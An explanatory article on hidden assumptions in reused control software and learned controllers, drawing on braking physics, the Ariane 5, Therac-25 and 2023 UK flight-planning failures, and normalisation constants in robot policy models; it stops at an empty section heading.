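# Hidden assumptions in reused control software and learned controllers

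## What does a controller assume, and what changes when it is reused?

A controller is software that turns measurements into commands for a machine or process. A thermostat's controller reads the room temperature and switches the boiler on or off. Cruise control reads a car's speed and adjusts the engine. Aircraft, rockets, chemical plants and driverless taxis also depend on controllers, most of them far larger. Such software takes years to write and test, so engineers usually adapt a controller that worked on another machine. The reused code still depends on conditions that held on the earlier machine, and often nobody has written those conditions down.

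Sensors measure the quantity of interest, the controller processes their signals, and actuators (a valve, a motor, a brake) act on the machine, in the terms used by the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*. The sensors then measure the resulting change, and the next command depends on it. Engineers call this feedback, and the whole arrangement a closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, lists tolerance of change among the main benefits of feedback. A cruise control keeps correcting the gap between actual and desired speed, so it can hold 100 km/h in a car somewhat heavier than its designers planned for. A controller can therefore still work when some conditions differ, but the engine's power is limited, and a badly matched feedback loop can make a stable machine unstable.

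A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model trained on data or in simulation, such as a neural network that estimates a car's position in its lane from a camera image. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) points out that engineers typically train such networks on labelled examples without formal requirements. A trained network also has no line of code that an engineer could search for to find a doubtful number, as they could in hand-written code.

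A deployment is one particular use of a controller, defined by its machine, place, task and operating conditions. A controller's operating domain is the range of conditions its makers say it is intended for, such as dry or wet city streets below 60 km/h. Two deployments can both fall within this domain and still differ in a condition the domain doesn't specify, such as the age of the asphalt.

### Guarantees and what they rest on

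A guarantee is a testable claim about how the controlled system behaves, derived from analysis or testing: the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. An assumption is a condition that must hold in the deployment for such a claim to be true there. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, connect the two in a formula with four ingredients. Two belong to the world: the real system *w* and the conditions *e* that it meets. The other two belong to the engineer's desk: the model *m* of the system, and the material *x* prepared beforehand, such as training data or calibration logs. An abstract guarantee Ĝ concerns only *m* and *x*. An operational guarantee G concerns *w* and *e*. An assumption A is a statement about all four at once, and the relation is:

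(*m*, *x* satisfy Ĝ) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* satisfy A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy G)

An engineer's proof about a model holds in the real world if the assumptions linking the two are true. Li and colleagues' example of an assumption that involves all four ingredients is "no distribution shift", which requires the observations that the real system produces in its surroundings to follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model.

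When engineers move the controller to another machine, its code, test record, model and prepared material come with it unchanged, and the proof about the model and prepared material is still valid. But the system and its conditions are new, so the fact that A held on the old machine does not establish that it holds on the new one.

The formula is a one-way implication from A to the guarantee. If A fails, the guarantee no longer follows, but the system may still behave well through luck or a generous margin. (Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition, which is stricter than their formula requires.) A controller can therefore run for months on a broken assumption without an accident, and those months then look like evidence that the design suits its new setting.

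Test results, like proofs, hold only under the conditions they assume. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in its text of August 2026, requires most new cars from September 2029 to brake automatically when a collision is imminent. The tests use a dry, uniform surface with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02 and a slope of at most 1 percent, at 0 to 40 °C, without rain or fog. The car has its original tyres and carries no more than 277 kg. These conditions are sensible for comparing cars, but a pass is evidence only about a lightly loaded car on a good dry road. An engineer who wants to rely on it for a loaded van in winter needs further evidence.

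### One braking rule, two roads

Take a controller that brakes for obstacles by a fixed rule. Friction between tyres and road slows the car, and the friction coefficient μ gives the largest braking force as a fraction of the car's weight. To stop, the brakes must remove all the kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the speed squared. The braking force, μ times the weight, removes it over the braking distance *d*. Set the two equal and the mass cancels:

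*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*)

Here *v* is the speed and *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with μ = 0.7, a common value for dry pavement, the car needs about 29 m to stop. A rule that applies full braking 30 m before an obstacle therefore stops the car about a metre short of it.

At μ = 0.35, the same car needs about 58 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle at roughly 14 m/s (50 km/h), even though every component has worked and the software has executed its rule correctly.

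A value of 0.35 is plausible. American highway designers plan for a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared, about 0.35 *g*, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) equates with braking friction on packed snow. According to FHWA's *Driver, Vehicle, and Roadway Characteristics Related to Driving in Wet Weather*, a water film of 0.002 inches (0.05 mm) reduces friction by 20 to 30 percent, which alone would stretch the 29 m to between 36 and 42 m. Friction also differs within a single road. It varies with time and place, according to FHWA's *Pavement Friction for Road Safety* (2023), partly because traffic polishes the stone in the surface. The polishing is worst on fast roads, on curves and on the approaches to junctions, where drivers need grip most, so a city-wide average would overestimate friction in those places.

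Why not build in the lowest plausible friction and be done with it? Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, worked out what that costs. They examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Intel company, that aims at provable safety. (Intel paid for the study and employed one of its authors.) Its minimum following distance is

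*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*f² / (2*b*f)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at *v*ᵣ and, in the worst case, goes on accelerating at *a* during its response time ρ; then it brakes with at least *b*ᵣ. The front car brakes from *v*f with at most *b*f. For two cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second, with a front car able to brake at up to 1 *g*, the rear car must keep 40.5 m if it can count on at least 0.6 *g* of its own. If it can count on only 0.05 *g*, as on ice, the figure is 695 m. No one would accept a car that kept such a gap on a summer motorway. Designers have to assume something better than the worst case, and whatever they assume can turn out false somewhere else.

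Whether a high or low friction estimate is the cautious choice depends on which car it describes. Overestimating friction is dangerous when the controller calculates its own car's braking, but underestimating it is dangerous for the car in front. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the controller underestimates the front car's grip, it underestimates how sharply that car can stop and leaves too small a gap. Using one "conservative" friction value for both cars would make one half of the calculation safer and the other more dangerous.

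The formula's derivation also has a hidden assumption, that the two cars are closest once both have stopped. Koopman and colleagues found cases where this is false. When the rear car has better brakes, the equation can make the cars overlap partway through braking, which would be a crash on the road, even though the rear car ends up behind the front one. They added a correction for those cases. The problem might never appear in a fleet of cars with similar brakes, but it could in a mixed fleet.

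### Five groups of assumptions

For someone about to reuse a controller, it helps to sort assumptions by what has to be checked in the new deployment.

| Group | A condition the first deployment met | What may differ in the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | Every reading fits the range of values the software can handle | A faster machine, a different sensor |
| Physical behaviour | Tyres grip at 0.7; the brakes are cool and dry | Road surface, load, wear |
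| Timing | A command takes effect within half a second | A slower computer, a longer network delay |
| Surroundings | Lane lines are visible; other drivers behave as usual | Weather, road layout, local habits |
| Human response | A driver brakes soon after a warning | Less alert or less practised drivers |

The first group includes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and assumptions about missing readings. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that is unusually explicit about how many readings can be missing. It allows at most *k* missing measurements in any *m* consecutive ones. An engineer can check that condition against the logs of a new sensor.

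At 20 m/s, an extra half-second of delay adds 10 m to the stopping distance, a third of the braking distance on the dry road above. Human reaction times vary far more than most computers' response times. FHWA reports brake reaction times from 0.64 seconds for alerted drivers to over 3.5 seconds for unalerted ones. In the Code of Federal Regulations tests that include driver braking, the pedal is pressed 1.0 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 3.5 seconds instead travels another 50 m before braking.

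The groups overlap, and when one condition fails, the controller can be less able to tolerate the failure of another. A wet road lowers friction and hides lane markings, so a controller with a reasonable margin for either problem alone may have no margin when they occur together.

### What researchers state and what they leave out

If engineers always listed their assumptions, reusing a controller would mostly mean checking each one. To find out how often researchers list theirs, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems that combine software with physical machinery: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on methods for keeping guarantees intact during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions, including ones the papers only implied, and 321 guarantees by hand. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags.

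Assumptions about the model made up 53.8 percent of all tags in the survey. Most of these concern the choice of mathematical description and how closely it matches the real machine. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5 percent. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions were a smaller share of the support for safety claims than for performance claims. This is surprising, because safety would seem to depend heavily on what the system can see. The survey suggests that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

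Papers rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks, whatever type of guarantee they gave, though networks are now common in these systems. The assumptions they did state usually described a property ensured during training, such as a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Most papers treated the network like any other smooth function in the model. If the guarantee later fails, this makes it hard to tell whether the network was responsible, or whether anyone had examined it. Many safety claims also held only if the system started in certain states, a condition that an engineer reusing the controller on another project could easily miss.

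These figures describe published research, and the gaps may be smaller in industry, where safety files are longer than conference papers. The survey left out research on human interaction and real-time scheduling, so its low counts for human behaviour and timing are weak evidence of how common those assumptions are. Li and colleagues also warn that the survey's broadest tag, for the choice of mathematical description, may have included some assumptions about sensing or networks. Even so, someone who reuses a published controller with a learned component will probably not find in the paper what that component needs to work.

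Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed an autonomous aircraft system without its neural network and computed the condition the network's outputs would have to meet for the system to stay safe. This condition is the weakest possible, so it admits every network that would keep the system safe. The next user then has a written requirement, but still needs to check whether a particular network meets it on each new runway.

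### What a second channel protects against

Engineers' standard protection against broken parts is redundancy. They build two or more channels that can each perform the same function, so that the function survives if one channel fails. An aircraft may carry several flight computers for this reason. Redundancy works well against random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out memory chip, because each unit has its own hardware and a fault in one usually leaves the others working.

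A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the code or the trained model, so every copy contains it from the start. It can have no effect for years, until an input triggers it. If two identical channels receive that input, both go wrong together, which is a type of common-cause failure. The probability of losing both is then no longer the product of their individual failure probabilities. Comparing the channels doesn't reveal the fault either, because both produce the same wrong answer. For example, two braking computers that assume a friction coefficient of 0.7 will both calculate that 30 m is enough to stop, even on packed snow.

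The value 0.7 suited the road the engineers chose it for, and a reviewer there would have found no fault in either computer. When the controller was reused elsewhere, that value became a design fault in both channels at the same time.

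## Has reused control software failed in this way before?

The best-documented case is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket after its launch from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its motion, and both ran software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, both units stopped within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, asked an Inquiry Board of nine experts to find the cause. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), appeared about six weeks after the accident, and all later arguments about the cause start from it.

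### What happened on Flight 501

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling the nozzles of its main engine and two boosters. An on-board computer worked out the nozzle commands from the measurements of an inertial reference system, usually known by its French initials, SRI. The SRI used laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate the rocket's velocity and attitude (the direction it was pointing). The rocket had two SRIs with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby. If the active unit failed, the on-board computer would switch to the standby.

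The SRI's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch by finding the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stood still on the pad. Alignment is meaningless in flight, because the function treats the rocket's real movement as sensor error. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown, and engineers let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after that. If the countdown stopped in those last few seconds, the launch team could then restart it quickly instead of repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but its engineers kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

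On Ariane 5 the function would have run until about 40 seconds after lift-off. The failure came about 10 seconds before that, in these steps:

1. The alignment function calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, or BH, an indicator of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so BH became much larger.
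2. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. In the standby unit, BH passed that limit 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The processor raised an exception, the signal that it cannot complete an operation.
3. The programmers had written no protection for this conversion, so the SRI's general rule for exceptions applied. The unit reported a failure, stored the details in memory and shut its processor down.
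4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit reached the same limit and shut down too. The standby had stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer processed as flight data. It swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
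6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and the forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended, about 4 km up.

The evidence for this sequence is unusually good. The debris fell near the launch pad, and searchers recovered both SRIs. The active unit's memory held details missing from the radio record, because only the first unit to fail could transmit them and the active unit failed second. Engineers then ran the SRI software on the ground with the flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

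No component had broken, and the number that triggered the shutdowns had no use after lift-off. In the Inquiry Board's words, the shutdown rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The rule was itself based on the assumption that an exception would come from a random hardware fault, which the other unit would not share. Restarting an SRI in mid-flight was not an option because it could not easily recalculate the rocket's attitude after a shutdown.

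### How the range limit stayed hidden

Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They wanted to keep the SRI computer's workload below 80 percent, which left too little capacity to protect every conversion. So they examined each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range.

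Several contractual partners made that decision together, but the Inquiry Board found no justification for it in the source code. Because there was so much other documentation, the assumption was in effect "obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

The assumption was true on Ariane 4, and a rough calculation suggests that it held by a wide margin. Ariane 5 reached the limit after about 30 seconds, with horizontal velocity growing at five times Ariane 4's rate. If BH was proportional to horizontal velocity, and velocity rose steadily from lift-off, Ariane 4 would have used just over a quarter of the range by the time the function stopped at 40 seconds. But the Board also found that the designers had not analysed or fully understood which values BH could take after lift-off, so Ariane 4's successful flights bore out an assumption that nobody had properly worked out.

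The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification, so the supplier had no figures for the new rocket to compare with the limit. The specification also left out the restrictions that came from how the supplier had built the software, so someone who knew the trajectory would not have found the limit there to compare it with.

Testing could still have exposed the error, even if nobody knew what to look for. The supplier tested the SRI rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but nobody tested it with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. Engineers can't feasibly reproduce a rocket's full acceleration on the ground, but they could have fed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotated it. The Board concluded that such a test would have revealed the failure.

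The closed-loop tests, in which the flight software steered a simulated rocket, were a second opportunity to catch the fault. Engineers simulated complete flights, including degraded trajectories and equipment failures, with many real components connected, but they used software models in place of the two SRIs. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release about the findings, adds that the simulations left out the alignment function. The SRI's own tests used the real unit but did not include the trajectory, so neither set of tests ran the real unit on the trajectory.

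The original plan had included the real SRIs. In 1992 the project dropped them for four reasons. Engineers would already have qualified the units separately, and the test electronics could not match the precision of real measurements. Simulating a failed unit required a model anyway. The test facility also worked in steps of 6 milliseconds, while the SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond, which made the two harder to connect. The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in treating separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, as proof that the unit suited Ariane 5. For a test of the whole system, it would have preferred to include the real unit, even at lower precision.

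### What the Board recommended

Of the 14 measures in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the fifth deals most directly with hidden assumptions. It is to review all flight software, including software embedded in other equipment, and identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment provides. Engineers should then check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use, and verify the range of every internal or communication variable.

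The Board also recommended measures to support such a review. Specifications and test requirements should include trajectory data, reviewers should receive an explicit list of restrictions on each item of equipment, and the documents that justify a design should get as much attention as its code. Outside reviewers should consider the substance of an argument instead of just confirming that someone had done a check.

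Two narrower measures would probably have saved this flight. One was to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run only necessary software in flight. The other was to have sensors keep sending data after an error. The rocket could have flown on if an SRI had kept sending its best estimate of attitude. ESA said the programme would act on all the recommendations, including removing the processor shutdown and testing the SRI electronics with simulated real trajectories.

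The Board also objected to the programme's general assumption that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. It wanted engineers to assume instead that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

### The dispute over the cause

The Inquiry Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the SRI's software, which inadequate analysis and testing had missed. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, used the same findings to argue in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the programmers had correctly implemented an incomplete specification. He blamed system engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into a complete specification for each part of a system before anyone builds it.

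Le Lann's best argument is a thought experiment in which engineers build the conversion into a chip instead of writing it in software, with the same 16 bits for the result. The rocket would still have been lost, and investigators would have called it a hardware design error. The number of bits that BH needs depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which a programmer cannot work out from the code and has to get from someone who knows the flight. Le Lann argues that a rigorous method would have required the project to ask a flight engineer for the range of BH on Ariane 5, and to write down that alignment must stop after lift-off.

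Le Lann is less convincing when he says that the Board concentrated almost entirely on software. Its recommendations also cover trajectory data, tests of the complete system and clearer authority among the partners. ESA also blamed "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software" in its summary. In practice, Le Lann and the Board disagree mostly about the remedy. He wanted engineers to prove a system's design and dimensions correct before building it, using methods like those his own group had developed, and he considered testing a poor substitute.

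The Board and Le Lann disagree more substantially about redundancy. The Board described the duplication of Ariane 5's equipment as considerable, whereas Le Lann called it the weakest type imaginable. If up to *f* units can send wrong values instead of falling silent, a majority vote needs more than 2*f* units, so tolerating one such failure takes at least three. Le Lann acknowledged that a third identical SRI would not have saved Flight 501. He concluded that the units need to differ unless engineers can prove that the specification and design contain no faults.

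Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer offered a third explanation in *Design by Contract* (1997), calling the failure a "reuse specification error". In their view, the reasoning about horizontal bias (BH) had been right for Ariane 4, but nothing in the code warned the next user of the limit. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language in which each routine can carry a "contract" setting out the conditions for its use. The two proposed a precondition requiring BH to be no greater than a stated maximum. Tests could check this condition, and reviewers could compare every use of the routine with it. Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

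Ken Garlington, who had worked on safety-critical software, disagreed. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) lists the steps that would all have had to go right. The developers thought an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the condition. Even if they had, the SRI supplier's reviewers didn't have the flight profile they needed to see that Ariane 5 would violate it. A check during testing would also have missed the violation, because nobody tested the SRI on the Ariane 5 trajectory.

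Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It took an integer as input, but the SRI failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the failure would have come before the check. It also had no lower limit, so a value too negative for 16 bits would have passed. These mistakes would be easy to correct, but they show that a person can write an assumption down incorrectly even when they already know how the software failed.

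Leaving the check on during flight would not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and on Ariane 5 an unhandled exception shut the processor down. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves thought the limits on computing power would probably have ruled out an in-flight check.

The two sides moved closer in a later exchange on a web page that Jézéquel compiled. Robert Dewar, a supporter of the rival language Ada, objected that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash, and that crediting one language was advocacy. Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context.

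The evidence supports that claim, which is more modest than "probably yes". A contract would have recorded the limit of 32,767, but someone would still have had to obtain the Ariane 5 trajectory and compare the two. Seeing the limit might have prompted that person to ask for the trajectory. The case for an integrated test is stronger because, as Garlington pointed out, it would have exposed the overflow even if nobody had written the assumption down.

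### Therac-25: the protection was outside the software

Flight 501 combined reused software, an assumption that the new deployment made false, identical channels that stopped together, and no fallback. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had the first two. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

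AECL's earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 machines had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state, whatever its software commands. Nancy Leveson recounts that AECL relied more on the computer in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the existing safety mechanisms and interlocks. Its programmers started from the Therac-6 software and also reused some Therac-20 routines. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about those routines. Their reuse was discovered only after the Therac-20's software was found to contain a bug related to one of the Therac-25 accidents.

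The older machine could have the same bug without the same consequences because its hardware interlocks provided protection that the Therac-25 lacked. The reused code therefore relied on something outside the software to stop an unsafe beam, and a reviewer could have read every line of it without discovering this. The earlier machines' safety record was also misleading evidence about the software, since it was partly due to the interlocks.

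AECL's safety work did not correct this. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the case, notes that the first safety analysis left out the software, even though safety depended almost entirely on it. When problems began, investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and examined only that. The Ariane programme also tended to look for random hardware faults and trust the code.

The Therac-25 accidents involved coding errors, which Leveson and Turner describe as fairly unusual among computer-related accidents, whereas the Ariane software did what its specification required. Checking the Therac-25's assumptions about interlocks would have shown that a software error could now reach a patient, but it would not have found the error. Unlike Ariane, the Therac-25 had no pair of identical channels that stopped together. It is an example of lost diversity because AECL had removed some of the protection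 that worked differently from the software.

The evidence is also weaker than for Ariane 5. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, and Leveson's account in *Medical Devices* relies on publicly available documents. The underlying problem persists, however. Looking back 30 years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. An engineer who counts such a backup as independent protection is making much the same assumption.

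### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS, the company that runs the UK's air traffic service, lost both copies of its flight-plan processing system within about 20 seconds. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and that it probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

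The system took flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, extracted the part of each route that crossed UK airspace, and passed it on for display to air traffic controllers. It was not control software in the strict sense, but its two channels had the same weakness as Ariane 5's.

The trigger was a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. NATS's software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates did not appear there, and the third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained the code DVL, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which placed the flight's exit from UK airspace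 long before its entry. It then raised a critical exception and disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself after a critical exception.

The software treated waypoints with the same code as the same place. That assumption was false from the start, since more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. NATS knew this and had specified that the software must deal with duplicates, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, found the code more complex to write than expected and missed that logic. The system failed because the logic was missing, even though the requirement had been written down, which suggests that writing an assumption down is not enough.

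According to NATS, the system had been in use since September 2018 and had processed more than 15 million plans. The fault occurred only with a rare combination of route and waypoints, and NATS argued that it could not have been expected to test for it. Its own investigation recommended only that it keep applying its existing methods for setting design requirements. The CAA's panel, however, would have expected both companies to test a function that the specification explicitly called for, and it told NATS to review its software assurance. The panel has the better argument, because engineers could have tested whether the code handled duplicate waypoints without predicting the exact route of one flight in August 2023.

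The two channels had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier told the panel that the backup's main purpose was to cover hardware faults and failed connections. NATS used different software for the primary and the backup in its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, and said that cost was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

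Restarting the system didn't help because the message system that supplied the flight plans kept the problem plan at the front of a queue and resent it at each reconnection, which stopped the software again. More than four hours passed before NATS called the supplier, whose engineers found a way to move the plan out of the queue.

Meanwhile staff entered plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in busy periods. NATS also had four hours of stored flight data, and it restricted the number of flights. The CAA's panel found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result of the failure. NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and that wrong data might have reached air traffic controllers. Stopping was defensible because people on the ground could take over, though slowly. The same response destroyed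 Ariane 5 because nothing else could supply the rocket's attitude data.

| Element | Ariane 5 | Therac-25 | UK flight planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused software | Yes, almost unchanged | Yes, in part | No part in the failure; the fault dated from the system's introduction |
| Assumption made false by a new deployment | BH stays within 16 bits | Hardware stops an unsafe beam | No; the assumption about codes was always false for some routes |
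| Identical channels stopped by one input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fallback | None | Fewer interlocks than before | Manual entry at less than a tenth of the normal rate |

Of the three accidents, only Ariane 5 has every element. We also cannot tell from three accidents how often reuse goes wrong, because nobody sets up an inquiry when reused software works, as the SRI's did on Ariane 4. Leveson and Turner wrote more broadly in 1993 that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in software requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions, rather than errors in the code.

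## What assumptions does a learned controller carry from its training?

The Ariane 5 investigators could point to the one conversion that failed, but that is seldom possible with a trained controller. Some of its assumptions are in small files of constants that accompany the network, and others depend on where the camera was mounted or how often the robot accepts a command. The rest are spread through the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), of which a large robot model has billions.

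Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe a controlled machine with equations that help to locate these assumptions. For a controller that stays the same over time, they are:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ)

*y*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ, *v*ₖ)

*u*ₖ = π(*y*ₖ, *r*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the machine's state at step *k*, such as its position and speed, and *u*ₖ is the command. The function *f* is the physics that produces the next state, including disturbances *w* such as wind, and *h* describes the sensors, which turn the state into a measurement *y* with noise *v*. The controller π, which machine learning researchers call a policy, computes the command from the measurement and a target *r*.

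Training optimizes π for some objective using data from a particular *f* and *h*. Making the robot heavier changes *f*, and moving the camera changes *h*, but π remains fitted to the original *f* and *h*.

### How scaling constants go wrong

Networks train more easily when their inputs are of similar, moderate size, so engineers first rescale each measurement, a step called normalisation. A common method subtracts the mean of the training data and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread.

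Suppose a car's training speeds had a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s. A speed of 13 m/s is then normalized to 1. If the car is later deployed on a faster road and reaches 28 m/s, the normalized value is (28 − 10)/3 = 6, far from nearly everything in the training data. Many programs also clip extreme values to protect the network from a faulty sensor's absurd readings. With a limit of 5, the network receives 5 for any speed of 25 m/s or more, so this input would stay the same if the car sped up from 28 m/s to 35 m/s or slowed to 25 m/s.

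Another method maps the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data to −1 and 1 and clips values outside that range. If the training speeds follow a bell curve, those percentiles are about 3 and 17 m/s, and the network receives the value for 17 m/s at any higher speed.

An engineer might compute new constants from the new road, where the mean speed is 28 m/s. Without retraining, this makes the problem worse, because 28 m/s now becomes 0, which meant 10 m/s throughout training.

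| Treatment of 28 m/s | Number the network receives | Speed it stood for in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original constants, no clipping | 6 | 28 m/s, far outside the usual range |
| Original constants, clipped at 5 | 5 | 25 m/s |
| Percentile scaling, clipped at 1 | 1 | 17 m/s |
| New constants, old network | 0 | 10 m/s |

On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 57 m to stop from 28 m/s. A controller that brakes as if the car were going 25 m/s starts braking 45.5 m before the obstacle and hits it at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). With percentile clipping, the controller starts braking 21 m before the obstacle and hits it at about 22 m/s.

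The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect because an input of 0 looks ordinary, whereas an input of 6 looks odd to anyone who inspects it. The constants and the weights belong together because changing either one alone changes the effect of the other.

### Outputs need the right constants too

The network's output usually lies between −1 and 1, and software converts it into a physical command. If 1 meant a 5 cm step in training, the network outputs 0.4 to move the hand 2 cm. On a robot whose software treats 1 as a 10 cm step, the same output moves the hand 4 cm.

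Feedback corrects some of this, because the next measurement includes the error. If the controller normally closes a fraction *k* of the remaining distance at each step, each step multiplies that distance by 1 − *k*. On the new robot, the factor is 1 − 2*k*. With *k* = 0.3, the factor falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the robot arrives sooner and the mistake looks like an improvement. With *k* = 0.8, the factor falls from 0.2 to −0.6, so the hand overshoots by 60 percent of the distance and then swings back. With *k* = 1, the hand swings from one side of the target to the other indefinitely. A robot could therefore do well in a gentle demonstration and later overshoot badly on a brisker task.

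Open robot models depend heavily on these constants. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers from Stanford, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and the Toyota Research Institute trained it on 970,000 recorded episodes from many robots. Its seven outputs, all normalised, are changes in the hand's position and orientation plus a gripper command. To run the model on a robot, the user has to convert these outputs with statistics for that robot and dataset, selected with a key such as "bridge_orig".

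The choice of key can greatly change the resulting value. Along the first axis, an output of 1 becomes 0.028 with the Bridge statistics, 0.178 with those of a Google dataset, and 637 with those of a kitchen dataset, which evidently uses other units. All three keys are valid entries in the same list, so checking that a key exists doesn't show whether it suits the robot in use. The developers say that robots and setups missing from the training data are outside the model's scope, and advise collecting demonstrations and training the model further in those cases.

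Engineers call such further training on a smaller dataset fine-tuning, and it also lets them choose which constants to use. *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for Physical Intelligence's *openpi* collection of robotics models and code, describes two options. A user can reload the constants from the original training or compute new ones from their own data. If the new robot is similar to one in the original training, reloading makes its movements look more like those the network was trained on. The page advises trying both options and keeping whichever works better. Either can work because the weights adapt to the chosen constants during fine-tuning, which they cannot do if someone changes the constants afterwards.

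A difference in scale isn't always harmful. One user fine-tuned a Physical Intelligence model to clear tables, using demonstrations about five times slower than the average in the original dataset, DROID. Scaling them with DROID's statistics squeezed these slow movements into a small part of the available range, but the user reports in *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task* that new statistics did not improve the predictions. This is one informal comparison on recorded data, and the user adds that such data cannot show which version behaves better on a real robot.

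Rarely used movements cause a different problem. If a joint hardly moved in the training data, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it produces very large numbers. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a movement of 0.05 becomes 50. Physical Intelligence lists this as a possible reason training goes wrong and suggests adjusting the statistics by hand. This is a reasonable fix, but the adjusted number in the file no longer describes any data, and the next user needs to know why it is there.

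### Cameras, joints and clocks

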